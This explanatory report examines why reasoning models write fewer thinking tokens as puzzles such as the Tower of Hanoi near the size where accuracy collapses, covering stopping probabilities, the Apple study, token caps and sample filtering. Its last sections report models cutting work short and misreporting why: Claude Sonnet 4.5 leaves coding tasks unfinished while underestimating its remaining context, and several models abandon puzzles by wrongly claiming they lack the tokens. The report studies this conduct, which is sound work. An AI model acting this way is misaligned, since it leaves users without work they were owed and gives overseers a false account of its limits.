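# Why reasoning models spend fewer thinking tokens as problems approach failure

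## How a reasoning model comes to stop thinking

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate text before answering. Examples include OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking versions of Anthropic's Claude. The intermediate text usually gets longer as the problem gets harder. But experiments in 2025 found that on some puzzles it starts getting shorter near the puzzle size at which the model stops solving anything, even though the model is still well below its length limit. To see why this is odd and what might cause it, we need to know how the intermediate text ends.

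### The trace and its closing marker

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To write each token, a model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text.

A reasoning model works in the same way, but its output follows a fixed layout. *ESTAR* (2026), a paper on ending reasoning early, formally defines this layout as an opening marker, a run of thinking tokens, a closing marker, and a conclusion that contains the answer. The text between the markers is the trace, and the number of tokens in it is the number of thinking tokens. Some studies also count the final answer, which adds many tokens when the answer is a list of hundreds of moves.

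On hard problems, accuracy depends heavily on the trace. *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that inserts the closing marker at the start, leaving the trace empty, on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model from Alibaba. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it fell only from 95.1% to 92.6%.

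### Length as the outcome of many small chances

Nothing in this procedure fixes the length of the trace in advance. The closing marker is one entry in the vocabulary, and at each position the model gives it a score, just as it gives a score to "Wait", "So" and every other possible continuation. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(score / T) ÷ (sum of exp(score / T) over the whole vocabulary)

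T is the temperature, which sets how random the picks are. The trace ends the first time the model picks the closing marker. In this report, the "stopping rule" is whatever in the model determines when that happens. Nobody wrote this rule explicitly. It is contained in the model's weights, and an observer can see it only through the probability of the closing marker at each position.

A small change in that probability can greatly change the length of a trace. Suppose a model can stop only at checkpoints 500 tokens apart and has the same chance p of stopping at each. It reaches 1/p checkpoints on average, so its average trace is 500/p tokens long. A model with a 5% chance of stopping averages 20 checkpoints, or 10,000 tokens, while one with a 10% chance averages 10 checkpoints, or 5,000 tokens. The first model writes twice as much, even though the two have similar chances of continuing at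 any single checkpoint (95% and 90%).

Individual runs also vary widely around these averages. At a 5% chance of stopping, about half of all traces end within 7,000 tokens, while one in eight goes past 20,000. At 10%, only about one in seventy gets that far. Experimenters can therefore learn very little about a model's stopping rule from one trace and have to average over many. The model with the 5% chance would reach a 64,000-token limit in roughly one run in 700. Even when working normally, it would leave most of its allowance unused in nearly every run.

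In a real model, the chance of stopping depends on the question and on every token written so far. Several groups have shown that one can raise or lower it directly.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, recorded the model's activations at the point where the trace opens. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes on the way to the next token. They averaged these over hard maths questions and over easy ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Subtracting this direction from the activations while the model was running raised the score of the closing marker and shortened the traces, and adding it had the opposite effects. The final answer stayed the same length when they shortened the trace this way, and the scores of randomly chosen tokens moved far less than the marker's. These models therefore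 seem to have something like a length control, which works through the ordinary next-token probabilities.

Sheng and colleagues also found that a linear readout of the activations, taken before the model had written any thinking tokens, predicted the length of the trace, with a correlation of 0.84 in one model. They take this as a sign that the model plans the length in advance. But the result could also mean only that the activations encode how hard the question is, since hard questions get long traces. Their experiments used maths problems and mostly Qwen models, so it is unclear how far either interpretation generalizes.

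Song and colleagues' method compares the probabilities of the closing marker and the most probable other token at the ends of sentences, and stops the trace when the two are nearly equal. For most models they set the threshold at a log-probability difference of 0.1, so the trace stops when the other token is at most about 1.1 times as probable as the marker. If the model always picks its top-scoring token, this amounts to adding a small constant to the marker's score. Across the five models with that setting, thinking tokens fell by 8% to 30% on average over six maths and science benchmarks. The change in average accuracy ranged from a gain of a fraction of a point to a loss of four points. Since the method acts only when the two tokens are almost equally probable, traces must contain a fair number of these near-ties, and which token the model picks there noticeably affects how long the trace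 runs. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists similar methods, some of which raise the marker's score while others suppress words like "wait" that keep a trace going.

The chance that a model stops thinking often doesn't jump once it has found the answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, show a trace that contains the correct answer after 500 tokens and then continues for another 452. Across the three models they examined, more than half of the sampled responses to a standard maths test had unnecessary steps of this kind. Their explanation is that the marker that ends the thinking can have a rather low probability even after a short, sound chain of reasoning, so ordinary sampling tends not to select it.

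Huang and colleagues then tried a search that keeps several candidate traces going and retains those with the highest average probability per token. On 100 problems, the average trace of a 7-billion-parameter model shrank from 3,126 thinking tokens to 2,213, and accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. They conclude that the model implicitly knows when to stop. A difference of eight problems is weak evidence for that, although they report the same trend on other models and tests. The comparison does show that the same weights can produce traces of quite different lengths, depending on how one picks the tokens.

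Training sets the model's chances of producing the marker that closes its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a method in which the model makes 16 attempts at each question and a program checks the final answers. An update to the weights then makes the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable. R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, was rewarded for correct answers and proper use of the markers, with no constraint on the reasoning between them. The update also adjusts the probability of the closing marker, so when longer attempts succeed more often, training makes an early stop less likely, and R1-Zero's responses did grow steadily longer during training.

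### Token budget, tokens used and effort setting

The token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may generate. If the model reaches it, the software running the model cuts off the trace or answer, which is called truncation. In OpenAI's API, the budget covers both the thinking and the visible answer, and a run that reaches it returns the status "incomplete", sometimes before any of the answer has appeared.

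After each run, OpenAI's interface reports how many tokens the model used, which is separate from the budget. OpenAI says thinking usually takes between a few hundred and tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. The difference between budget and use makes the shrinking traces interesting. When a trace ends at 12,000 tokens under a ceiling of 64,000, the model stopped by producing the closing marker, not because it ran out of room.

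In the sections that follow, "token budget" always means a hard ceiling. Anthropic's developer documentation uses "budget" differently. Its *Extended thinking* page describes "budget_tokens", a target for the amount of thinking, and a separate setting, "max_tokens", which is the hard ceiling. The target goes into the prompt, so the model's probabilities can depend on it, and Anthropic warns that Claude may stop well before reaching it. An older version of the documentation, the *extended thinking* guide, called the same number a maximum and added that Claude might not use all of it, especially above 32,000 tokens. That warning applied whatever the problem. Claude models from version 4.7 on no longer accept "budget_tokens".

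Newer models instead have an effort setting, a coarse instruction about how much to think, such as low, medium or high (some models have more levels, from "none" to "max"). It does not fix a number of tokens, so at a single setting a model may write nothing before answering an easy question and a very long trace before answering a hard one. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls the setting "soft guidance" and explains that its value, too, becomes part of the prompt, where it can shift the chance of stopping at every position. Comparing trace lengths across problems therefore makes sense only if the effort setting stays the same.

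### Harder problems and the accuracy collapse

Testing how the length of a model's reasoning changes with difficulty requires problems that get harder in a controlled way. School and competition maths problems don't suit this well, because any two usually differ in more than difficulty. Puzzles are easier to control, and the Tower of Hanoi comes up most often in this debate.

The puzzle has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the whole stack to the third peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. A simple method is to move the N − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the N − 1 smaller disks on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one.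 The minimum is 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 31 for five, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Adding disks increases only the amount of work, because the rules and the method stay the same.

The problem size, N, sets how large a puzzle is, so it can be used to compare versions of one puzzle but not different puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study that started the debate, also used a game in which red and blue checkers swap places along a line. With ten checkers of each colour, that game takes at least 120 moves, while the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes at least 1,023. Even the number of moves is only a rough guide to how hard a puzzle is for a language model, because the model's training data may contain many worked examples of one puzzle and hardly any of another.

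As N grows, a model's success rate falls, and beyond a certain size it is close to zero. This fall is the accuracy collapse, and the size at which it happens varies by model and puzzle. The collapse itself is unsurprising, because a thousand-move solution gives a model many more chances to make a mistake than a seven-move one, and one wrong move can ruin the whole solution.

The length of the trace is harder to explain. A tower of ten disks takes four times as many moves as a tower of eight, so a model that works through the moves in its trace should write more as the puzzle grows, until it reaches its token budget. OpenAI describes its own models this way, as using fewer tokens on simple tasks and thinking harder on complex ones. The chance of stopping at each checkpoint should therefore fall as the puzzle grows. If the average trace instead gets shorter, well before the budget runs out,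 then either the measurement is misleading or the chance of stopping has risen. A rise from 5% to 10% would cut the average trace in half.

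## The experiments that found thinking rising and then falling

In the first half of 2025, three groups measured how trace length changes with puzzle difficulty. One saw it level off on hard puzzles, another saw it fall in one of four models, and the third, at Apple, reported a fall in every model it tested. The groups used different puzzles and definitions of difficulty, so their results can't simply be combined.

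### A plateau on logic grids

An early sign came in February 2025, when Lin, Le Bras and colleagues published *ZebraLogic*, which tested language models on logic grid puzzles. The clues in these puzzles determine who lives in which house, what each person drinks, what hobby each has and so on. They generated 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of 25 grid sizes, ranging from two houses with two attributes each to six houses with six.

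Grid size is only a rough measure of difficulty, because one puzzle may follow directly from its clues while another on the same size grid requires a lot of trial and error. So Lin and colleagues also ran Z3, a widely used automatic solver, 32 times on every puzzle and counted its conflicts. A conflict occurs when the solver reaches a contradiction and has to retract an assumption. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by simple forward deduction.

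OpenAI hides the reasoning traces of its o1 models but reports their length, which was enough for this comparison. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview used about 400 hidden tokens per conflict, or roughly 8,000 tokens near the top of that range. Above 30 conflicts, the token count levelled off. At 400 tokens per conflict, a puzzle with 40 conflicts would have used about 16,000 tokens.

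Lin and colleagues suggest that o1-preview "may have reached its maximum reasoning capacity" for a model of its size, but they did not test this. The plateau could also come from the difficulty measure. Z3's conflicts measure how much its search method has to backtrack, and above about 30 conflicts, they may no longer track how much reasoning a puzzle requires from a language model.

o1-preview was also still solving some of the hardest puzzles. When the puzzles are grouped by number of possible arrangements, its success rate fell from 98.1% in the smallest group to 88.2%, 59.5% and then 17.0% in the largest. Because accuracy never collapsed to zero, these data might not show a decline in thinking tokens that starts only at that collapse.

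Another result is evidence against a decline. Across the puzzles as a whole, o1-preview usually wrote more hidden tokens when it got a puzzle wrong than when it got one right. However, this comparison mixes easy puzzles with hard ones, and hard puzzles produce both long traces and wrong answers, so it does not show whether failed attempts are longer or shorter at a fixed difficulty.

### A peak in one model out of four

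The first actual fall in thinking appeared a month later. Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*, used Tents, a puzzle on a rectangular grid in which some cells contain trees. The player must place one tent next to each tree so that no two tents touch, even diagonally, and every row and column contains the number of tents written at its edge. The problem size is the number of cells, so a 10-by-10 grid has size 100.

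Tents suits this question well for two reasons. First, an ordinary program can solve it in time proportional to the number of cells, so we would naturally expect thinking to grow at the same rate. Second, the answer is short, with one digit per cell. A 10-by-10 puzzle takes 100 digits, far less than the list of moves for a tower of ten disks. If thinking falls on large Tents puzzles, the length of the answer is unlikely to be the cause.

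Estermann and Wattenhofer gave four models the same prompt, with the rules and the starting grid: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They counted all the tokens a model generated, including the answer. Google did not disclose Gemini's thinking tokens, so they used its response time instead. The experiment was small and cost about 80 dollars in total.

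On the puzzles that the models solved, token use grew roughly linearly with puzzle size for R1 and o3-mini. The slopes were nearly the same, although R1 used more tokens at every size. The linear fit was weaker for QwQ, which solved few puzzles larger than 20 to 25 cells. No model solved a puzzle larger than 100 cells, and o3-mini got that far only at its high effort setting.

These fits leave out failed attempts, so they cannot show what happens once a model stops succeeding. With failures included, o3-mini's token use rose until about size 100 and then fell. No model solved anything larger, so every attempt on the falling side was a failure. The peak coincides with the limit of what the model could solve, at least as closely as such a small experiment can show.

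The authors call this a potential "frustration" effect, in which greater complexity no longer brings a proportional increase in reasoning. The label is harmless but explains little. The definition fits the plateau in the logic grids as well as it fits a fall, and the experiment didn't test whether the model contains anything resembling frustration.

R1, QwQ and Gemini showed no such peak. QwQ is the strongest evidence against the idea that failing is enough to make a model think less, because it began to fail at smaller sizes than any other model, and most of the range lay beyond what it could reliably solve. R1 is weaker evidence, since it kept solving puzzles up to larger sizes and the experiment may have ended too soon after its limit to catch a decline.

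### A fall on four puzzles

The Apple study followed in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, the game with red and blue checkers (which they call Checker Jumping), River Crossing, and Blocks World. They increased the problem size N of each puzzle while keeping its rules the same, or nearly the same.

In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player must combine two stacks, containing N blocks in total, into one stack in a given interleaved order, moving only one top block at a time.

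| Puzzle | What N counts | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 | at 8 or 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 | on puzzles of the order of 10 moves |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | 11 for three pairs, then nearly linear | at about 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | blocks | nearly linear in N | by 30 blocks |

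The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take around 100 moves, but consistently failed at River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles that take around ten moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. They use N only to track a model's behaviour within each puzzle.

Even within River Crossing, the boat's capacity changes along with N, from two people for two or three pairs to three people for larger groups. The number of people and the boat's capacity both increase between three and four pairs, so a bend in the token curve there is hard to interpret.

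The study measured thinking tokens for five model configurations: o3-mini at medium and high effort, DeepSeek-R1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on. The researchers took 25 samples per puzzle size at a temperature of 1.0 and set the token budget to 64,000 for Claude and the DeepSeek models.

A simulator then carried out each answer move by move. An answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, though a Tower of Hanoi solution did not have to be the shortest. A model can therefore make dozens of correct moves and still have a success rate of zero. At eight disks, where models begin to fail, the first wrong move typically came around move 50 of 255, and at ten disks it came around move 100 of 1,023.

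In all five configurations, thinking tokens rose with N at first, then began to fall near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the puzzles kept growing. The authors describe the fall as most pronounced in the two o3-mini configurations and less severe in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They do not rank the two DeepSeek models.

An appendix plots each puzzle separately for o3-mini, R1 and Claude. Each run is a mark, green if correct and red if not, and a line shows the average at each puzzle size. The authors say only that the peaks occur at a threshold that differs by model and lies close to the accuracy collapse. On the Tower of Hanoi, R1 still solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. On Blocks World, it solved 44.1% of puzzles with four blocks, and the authors put its collapse at 30.

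With 25 samples, every success rate should be a multiple of 4%, but 18.2% and 44.1% are not, so they must come from some other number of runs. The paper does mention a filter that removes samples not written in the requested format. The next section discusses how such a filter can affect an average.

They counted the tokens in the traces, including those by Claude and DeepSeek, with a tokenizer that OpenAI built for its own models. Different tokenizers split the same text into somewhat different numbers of tokens, so using this one may shift the height of a curve. It is unlikely to turn a rise into a fall, because all the traces on one curve come from the same model and contain the same kind of text.

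Random variation is a bigger concern. If a model had the same chance of stopping after each token, the average length of 25 traces would typically be off by about a fifth, and the difference between two such averages would be off by more than a quarter of the average length. A dip of that size from one puzzle size to the next could then be chance. Real traces may vary less, and chance is a much less likely explanation for a fall that continues over several sizes in several models. But confirming a mild decline, like Claude's, on a particular puzzle takes more samples than confirming a steep one.

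### What the prompt asked the models to write

The Apple prompts make the fall more surprising, because all four instructed the model to include the complete list of moves whenever it explored a possible solution in its thinking. For a tower of twelve disks, a complete list has at least 4,095 moves, and each move takes several tokens because it is written as a disk and two pegs.

A model that followed this instruction and explored even one full solution would therefore roughly double the length of its trace with each added disk, until it reached the token budget. When traces get shorter between, say, nine and twelve disks, the model can't be doing this and must be writing partial lists, describing the method in general terms, or moving on to the answer without a full candidate solution. So the falling curve on this puzzle reflects a change in what the model writes, but token counts alone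 don't show which change.

On Blocks World and River Crossing, the same instruction has a much weaker effect because the list of moves grows only about linearly. A fall in thinking tokens on these puzzles therefore has less to do with how many tokens it takes to write out the list. The four puzzles affect trace length in quite different ways, even though their curves have a similar shape.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in picking tokens causes the accuracy collapse by rerunning R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the top-scoring token. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi, one disk earlier than before, and at four blocks on Blocks World instead of 30.

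They conclude that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse and even delays it slightly. This seems fair for the Tower of Hanoi. For Blocks World, "slightly" understates the difference between four blocks and 30, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because repeated runs of the same puzzle at temperature zero produce nearly the same trace. The 25 runs therefore amount to little more than one attempt, and a model that normally solves a puzzle 44% of the time will fail a single attempt more often than not. The test also concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the traces would still get shorter without sampling.

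### What the revision changed

A revised version of the paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. The most important change is that it no longer includes Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks or River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs.

Both groups of puzzles were poor tests. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. A tower of 15 disks needs 32,767 moves, which would exceed 64,000 tokens even at two tokens a move. Critics had emphasized such problems, and an appendix in the NeurIPS version responds to the criticism. The revised paper also adds results for QwQ-32B, a later model related to the one Estermann and Wattenhofer had tested.

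The wording changed along with the range:

- The original appendix reported "a consistent pattern" of rising and then falling tokens across all three models it plotted in detail. The revised appendix reports a common pattern "across most experiments", without naming the exceptions.
- Accuracy had collapsed to zero in the original and collapses to "near-zero" in the revision.
- The models had operated well below their length limits, and now they are "mostly" doing so.
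- As examples of sizes at which models with and without thinking both fail, the original gave towers of more than 15 disks and Blocks World puzzles with more than 40 blocks. The revision gives 8 disks or more and 30 blocks or more.

The decline survives these changes, but in a weaker form. R1's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapses at nine disks, which leaves sizes nine to twelve for checking whether its traces get shorter after the collapse. Claude fails at River Crossing with three pairs, which leaves three, four and five. All of these puzzles have solutions, and the removals did not affect Checker Jumping or Blocks World. So the impossible puzzles did not create the effect, but on two of the four puzzles the evidence for a decline after the collapse now comes from only a few sizes, and on River Crossing the boat also changes between two of those sizes.

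The words "most" and "mostly" also matter. "Mostly" below the limit implies that some runs came near it, and a run cut off at 64,000 tokens would have been longer without the limit. If such runs are common at some sizes and rare at others, they distort the average.

### From a falling average to a "scaling limit"

Shojaee and colleagues observed that average thinking tokens fall as N passes the point of collapse, mostly with plenty of budget left. They go further in interpreting this decline, calling it "a counterintuitive scaling limit" in the abstract and taking it in the main text to suggest a fundamental limitation in how far the models' thinking can scale with problem complexity.

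The word "limit" fits the logic grids better than it fits these puzzles. When o1-preview's token count levels off on the grids, the model may have reached the most it can do. But a model whose traces get shorter on larger puzzles has already written longer ones on smaller versions of the same puzzle, so an inability to produce the tokens can't explain why it stops earlier.

A more charitable reading is that the limit concerns how the models use thinking. The authors write that the models fail to take advantage of the additional computation available to them, which assumes that longer traces would have solved more puzzles. The token curves cannot show this, because they record only how much a model wrote when left to stop by itself. If a model would have failed regardless, stopping early did not reduce the number of puzzles it solved.

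Another result in the paper makes it less obvious that longer thinking would have helped. For the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, Shojaee and colleagues put a complete solution procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry out the steps. They expected this to make the task much easier, since working out a method should take far more computation than following one. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same sizes. If the models had failed only because they stopped searching for a method too soon, the procedure should have helped a lot. The researchers conclude that the models also have trouble executing steps reliably. This seems likely to be the larger part of the problem on the Tower of Hanoi.

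Both studies included R1. Its traces got shorter on Apple's puzzles but showed no peak on Tents, although it reached its limit there too. A fundamental limitation relative to complexity should appear in both places. The Tents result doesn't refute one, because the experiment was small and may have stopped too early to show it. But the difference would also make sense if the decline depends on the task, for instance on whether a model can replace a long list of moves with a short description of the pattern. Tents has no such shortcut, because each grid is different and the answer is just the grid.

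The two studies do agree that o3-mini showed the clearest fall, which they found on five different puzzles between them. This is the best-supported observation in the three studies, but also the hardest to investigate, because OpenAI hides o3-mini's traces too. Researchers can read the traces of R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check what the models were doing when they stopped, but the fall was milder in Claude and depended on the puzzle in R1.

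## Token caps, discarded samples and answers too long to write

The average number of thinking tokens can fall even if no complete attempt at the puzzle gets shorter. This can happen if the experimenters exclude the longest runs, or if a growing share of runs are brief sketches while the complete attempts keep getting longer. A model may also write less because the full answer would be extremely long. None of these explanations requires a limit on reasoning, so they are worth checking first.

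### Runs that hit the cap

Suppose a model attempts a puzzle ten times with a budget of 64,000 tokens per attempt. Five attempts reach the budget and are cut off, and the other five average 20,000 tokens. If the experimenters drop the five cut-off attempts, they report an average of 20,000. The true average is at least (5 × 64,000 + 5 × 20,000) ÷ 10 = 42,000, and probably more, because the cut-off attempts would have continued for an unknown length.

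This creates a false decline if cut-offs become more common as the puzzle grows. If all ten runs finished on the next smaller puzzle, with an average of 30,000 tokens, the reported average would fall from 30,000 to 20,000 while the true average rose to at least 42,000. Counting each cut-off run as 64,000 tokens would avoid the false decline. The average would still be too low, but it would rise with every additional cut-off. A cap can therefore flatten a rising curve, but it can't make the curve turn down unless someone also discards runs.

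Shojaee and colleagues discarded some samples, keeping only those in the requested format, which included the list of moves. A run that reaches its budget in the middle of the trace has no final answer, so it would presumably fail this filter. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), in which a model solves a huge Tower of Hanoi one step at a time, includes such a run. The model makes an early mistake about which moves are legal, then loops until it reaches the token limit without giving an answer in the correct format. A format filter would remove this run, which is also one of the longest.

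The Apple paper doesn't report how many samples the filter removed, and readers can't reliably infer from its success rates how many runs are missing near the collapse. R1's 18.2% on eight disks could be 4 successes in 22 runs, perhaps because the filter removed three of the 25. But its 44.1% on four blocks requires at least 34 runs, more than the paper describes.

The filter could also have hidden part of a real decline. When the model describes the pattern of moves instead of listing them, its answer also breaks the requested format, and its trace is probably short. Dropping such runs raises the average trace length. So the filter may have shifted the curves up or down, depending on whether it removed more of these runs or more cut-off runs.

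There is some evidence that cut-offs were rare, at least on smaller towers. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 towers of up to eight disks with a budget of only 30,000 tokens. No runs were cut off, yet success rates fell to nearly zero. They did not repeat their trials or test nine to twelve disks, where any decline after the collapse would have to appear. But their result makes it unlikely that many eight-disk runs in the Apple experiments reached 64,000 tokens.

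Token caps can cause failures. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, found that accuracy on basic arithmetic fell from 72% to 44% when they limited reasoning models to 1,024 tokens. Without the limit, such models often wrote several thousand tokens on these tasks. Failures caused by a cap are easy to identify because the failed runs cluster exactly at the cap. In the Apple study, most runs ended well below the cap.

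Ending runs early can produce a similar dip. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi over a series of requests and added up the tokens across them. The total dropped from eight disks onwards. They warn that this total depends heavily on where the first mistake comes, because a run that fails on its first request has hardly any tokens to add up.

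### Complete and abbreviated attempts in one average

An average can also mislead when it includes every run. Suppose that on one puzzle, 90% of a model's runs are full attempts that use 15,000 thinking tokens each, and the other 10% are abbreviated attempts that use 3,000 each. In an abbreviated attempt, the model gives a pattern, a program or part of the solution instead of the full list of moves. The average is 0.9 × 15,000 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 13,800 tokens.

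On a larger puzzle, full attempts grow to 20,000 tokens, but only half of the runs are full attempts. The average is now 0.5 × 20,000 + 0.5 × 3,000 = 11,500, a sixth lower than before, even though full attempts grew by a third and abbreviated ones stayed the same length. With these lengths, the average drops below its earlier value once more than about 36% of runs are abbreviated.

Unlike the false decline from discarded runs, this one is real, since the model does write less on average. The average falls because the model makes full attempts less often, not because it puts less work into each one, so an explanation has to account for why full attempts become rarer. Random variation also matters more here. With 25 runs split evenly between full attempts and the rest, chance typically shifts the share of full attempts by about ten percentage points, which moves the average by about 1,700 tokens.

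The trace lengths of individual runs would show whether a model is gradually shortening all its attempts or abbreviating more of them. In the first case, the lengths form one group that shifts downward as problems get larger. In the second, they form two groups, and the shorter group's share of runs grows. Shojaee and colleagues plot individual runs in their appendix, but they discuss the average at each problem size and don't separate full attempts from abbreviated ones.

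### The length of a full list of moves

A model has an obvious reason to abbreviate its answer to the Tower of Hanoi, because the list of moves roughly doubles with every disk. This was the main argument of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply to the Apple study. Lawsen wrote this short comment with Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, which he credits with most of the writing.

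The argument originally assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves so far at every step of its reasoning, but readers pointed out that on large towers models go straight to the final list. Under the original assumption, the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves, roughly as 5 × (2^N)², and a 64,000-token budget runs out at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse almost completely. The runs by Su and colleagues confirm the readers' correction, because the formula gives more than 300,000 tokens for eight disks and none of their runs reached 30,000.

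In the current version, Lawsen counts the final list only once, at about 10 tokens per move:

tokens ≈ 10 × (2^N − 1) + C

C is a small allowance for setting up the problem and formatting the answer. But the Apple prompt called for the list in both the trace and the answer, so a model that followed it would need at least twice as many tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Tokens for a list in both trace and answer |
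|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 10,220 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 40,940 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |

A budget of 64,000 tokens can hold one list for towers of up to twelve disks, but two lists only for towers of up to eleven. Even a model that made no mistakes could not have followed the prompt within its budget on the largest tower in the revised Apple study, unless it used a more compact notation in its trace.

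This doesn't explain the collapse. Accuracy collapses at eight or nine disks, where both lists together take about 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges in the current version that this is well before the limit. He no longer claims that the models run out of room, and concludes instead that they end their answers early, perhaps because they are poorly calibrated about how much they can write.

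We can use the same arithmetic to test whether a trace abbreviates the solution. A trace with fewer tokens than the full list of moves cannot contain that list. Any trace under about 10,000 tokens must leave out some moves for a tower of ten disks, as must any trace under about 41,000 tokens for a tower of twelve. This minimum doubles with each added disk, so token use that levels off or falls will soon drop below it. For example, a trace of 30,000 tokens can hold the whole solution for eleven disks but not for twelve.

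The floor's accuracy depends on the estimate of 10 tokens per move. A model can use shorter notation in its trace than the prompt requires for the answer, and at 5 tokens per move, every number in the table would halve. The test can also only rule out a full list of moves in a short trace. It can't confirm one in a long trace, which the model may have filled with false starts.

The studies also exclude the final answer from their count of thinking tokens, so a model that moves the list of moves from its trace to its answer appears to think less, even if it writes more overall. Suppose that on eight disks, a model spends 2,000 tokens on the method, writes the list in its trace and then copies it into its answer. It uses 4,550 thinking tokens and 7,100 tokens in total. On ten disks, it spends the same 2,000 tokens on the method but writes the list only in its answer. Its thinking tokens fall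 by more than half, while its total output grows to 12,230.

These numbers are invented, but Lawsen's readers described the same behaviour, with models going straight to the final list on large towers. Plotting total output alongside thinking tokens would show how much of the decline comes from this shift.

### Models that stop to save space

Lawsen has two pieces of evidence that the models can solve the puzzle but don't write out the solution. The first is a model output that a Twitter user posted after trying to replicate the Apple results. In it, the model writes that the pattern continues, but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Models therefore do sometimes abbreviate and give length as the reason, but one example isn't enough to tell how often.

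The other is a small experiment with 15 disks. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short Lua program that prints the solution, instead of the solution itself. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, but notes that he couldn't afford enough trials for a proper statistical test. The recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook example, so a model can reproduce it without being able to carry out thousands of steps correctly. The result shows that the models can produce the method, but the Apple researchers had already found that giving them the method didn't help.

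Better evidence that models cut their work short to save space came from programming. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved in Devin, an AI system that carries out long coding tasks. The model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window, the total amount of text it can take into account at once, was nearly full. Often there was still plenty of room. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, though its estimates were very precise. Cognition calls the behaviour "context anxiety", and the name has stuck, although the observations can be explained without assuming that the model feels anything.

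Cognition also found a remedy. Its engineers switched on a version of the model with a window of one million tokens but kept actual use below 200,000, and the model then worked normally. The amount of text it could use hadn't grown, so the improvement presumably came from a change in the model's estimate of its limit. The company published no numbers, and the larger window was a test version that might have differed in other ways. Even so, this is closer to an experiment on anticipated limits than anything in the debate about the puzzles.

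Anthropic has described the same behaviour in its own model. When its engineers built a system for long programming tasks, Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work so readily that summarizing the earlier conversation to free up space wasn't enough. They had to restart it with an empty context window and notes from the previous session. The behaviour had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, and they dropped the restarts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how quickly assumptions about a model go out of date. Since the behaviour largely disappeared in a newer model, it is unlikely to be a necessary feature of reasoning models.

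This may not apply to the Apple puzzles. A coding session can fill the context window over several hours, but a puzzle starts with the window almost empty. Cognition also says Sonnet 4.5 was the first model it had seen that was aware of its context window, and the Apple study used older models.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for context anxiety in the Tower of Hanoi itself. They gave six models 270 puzzles with up to 12 disks and had a panel of language models check the reasoning for statements that the task needed more tokens than were available. They then separated failures in which the model abandoned the task and blamed a lack of resources from those in which it tried to solve the puzzle and got it wrong.

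Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned the task in 73.4% of its failures, R1 in 66.3%, Kimi K2 Thinking in 41.6%, OpenAI's o4-mini in 19.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 10.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 5.1%. On the hardest puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 gave up nearly every time. The Apple study also tested these two models, so abbreviation was probably common there too, unless the difference in prompts matters a great deal.

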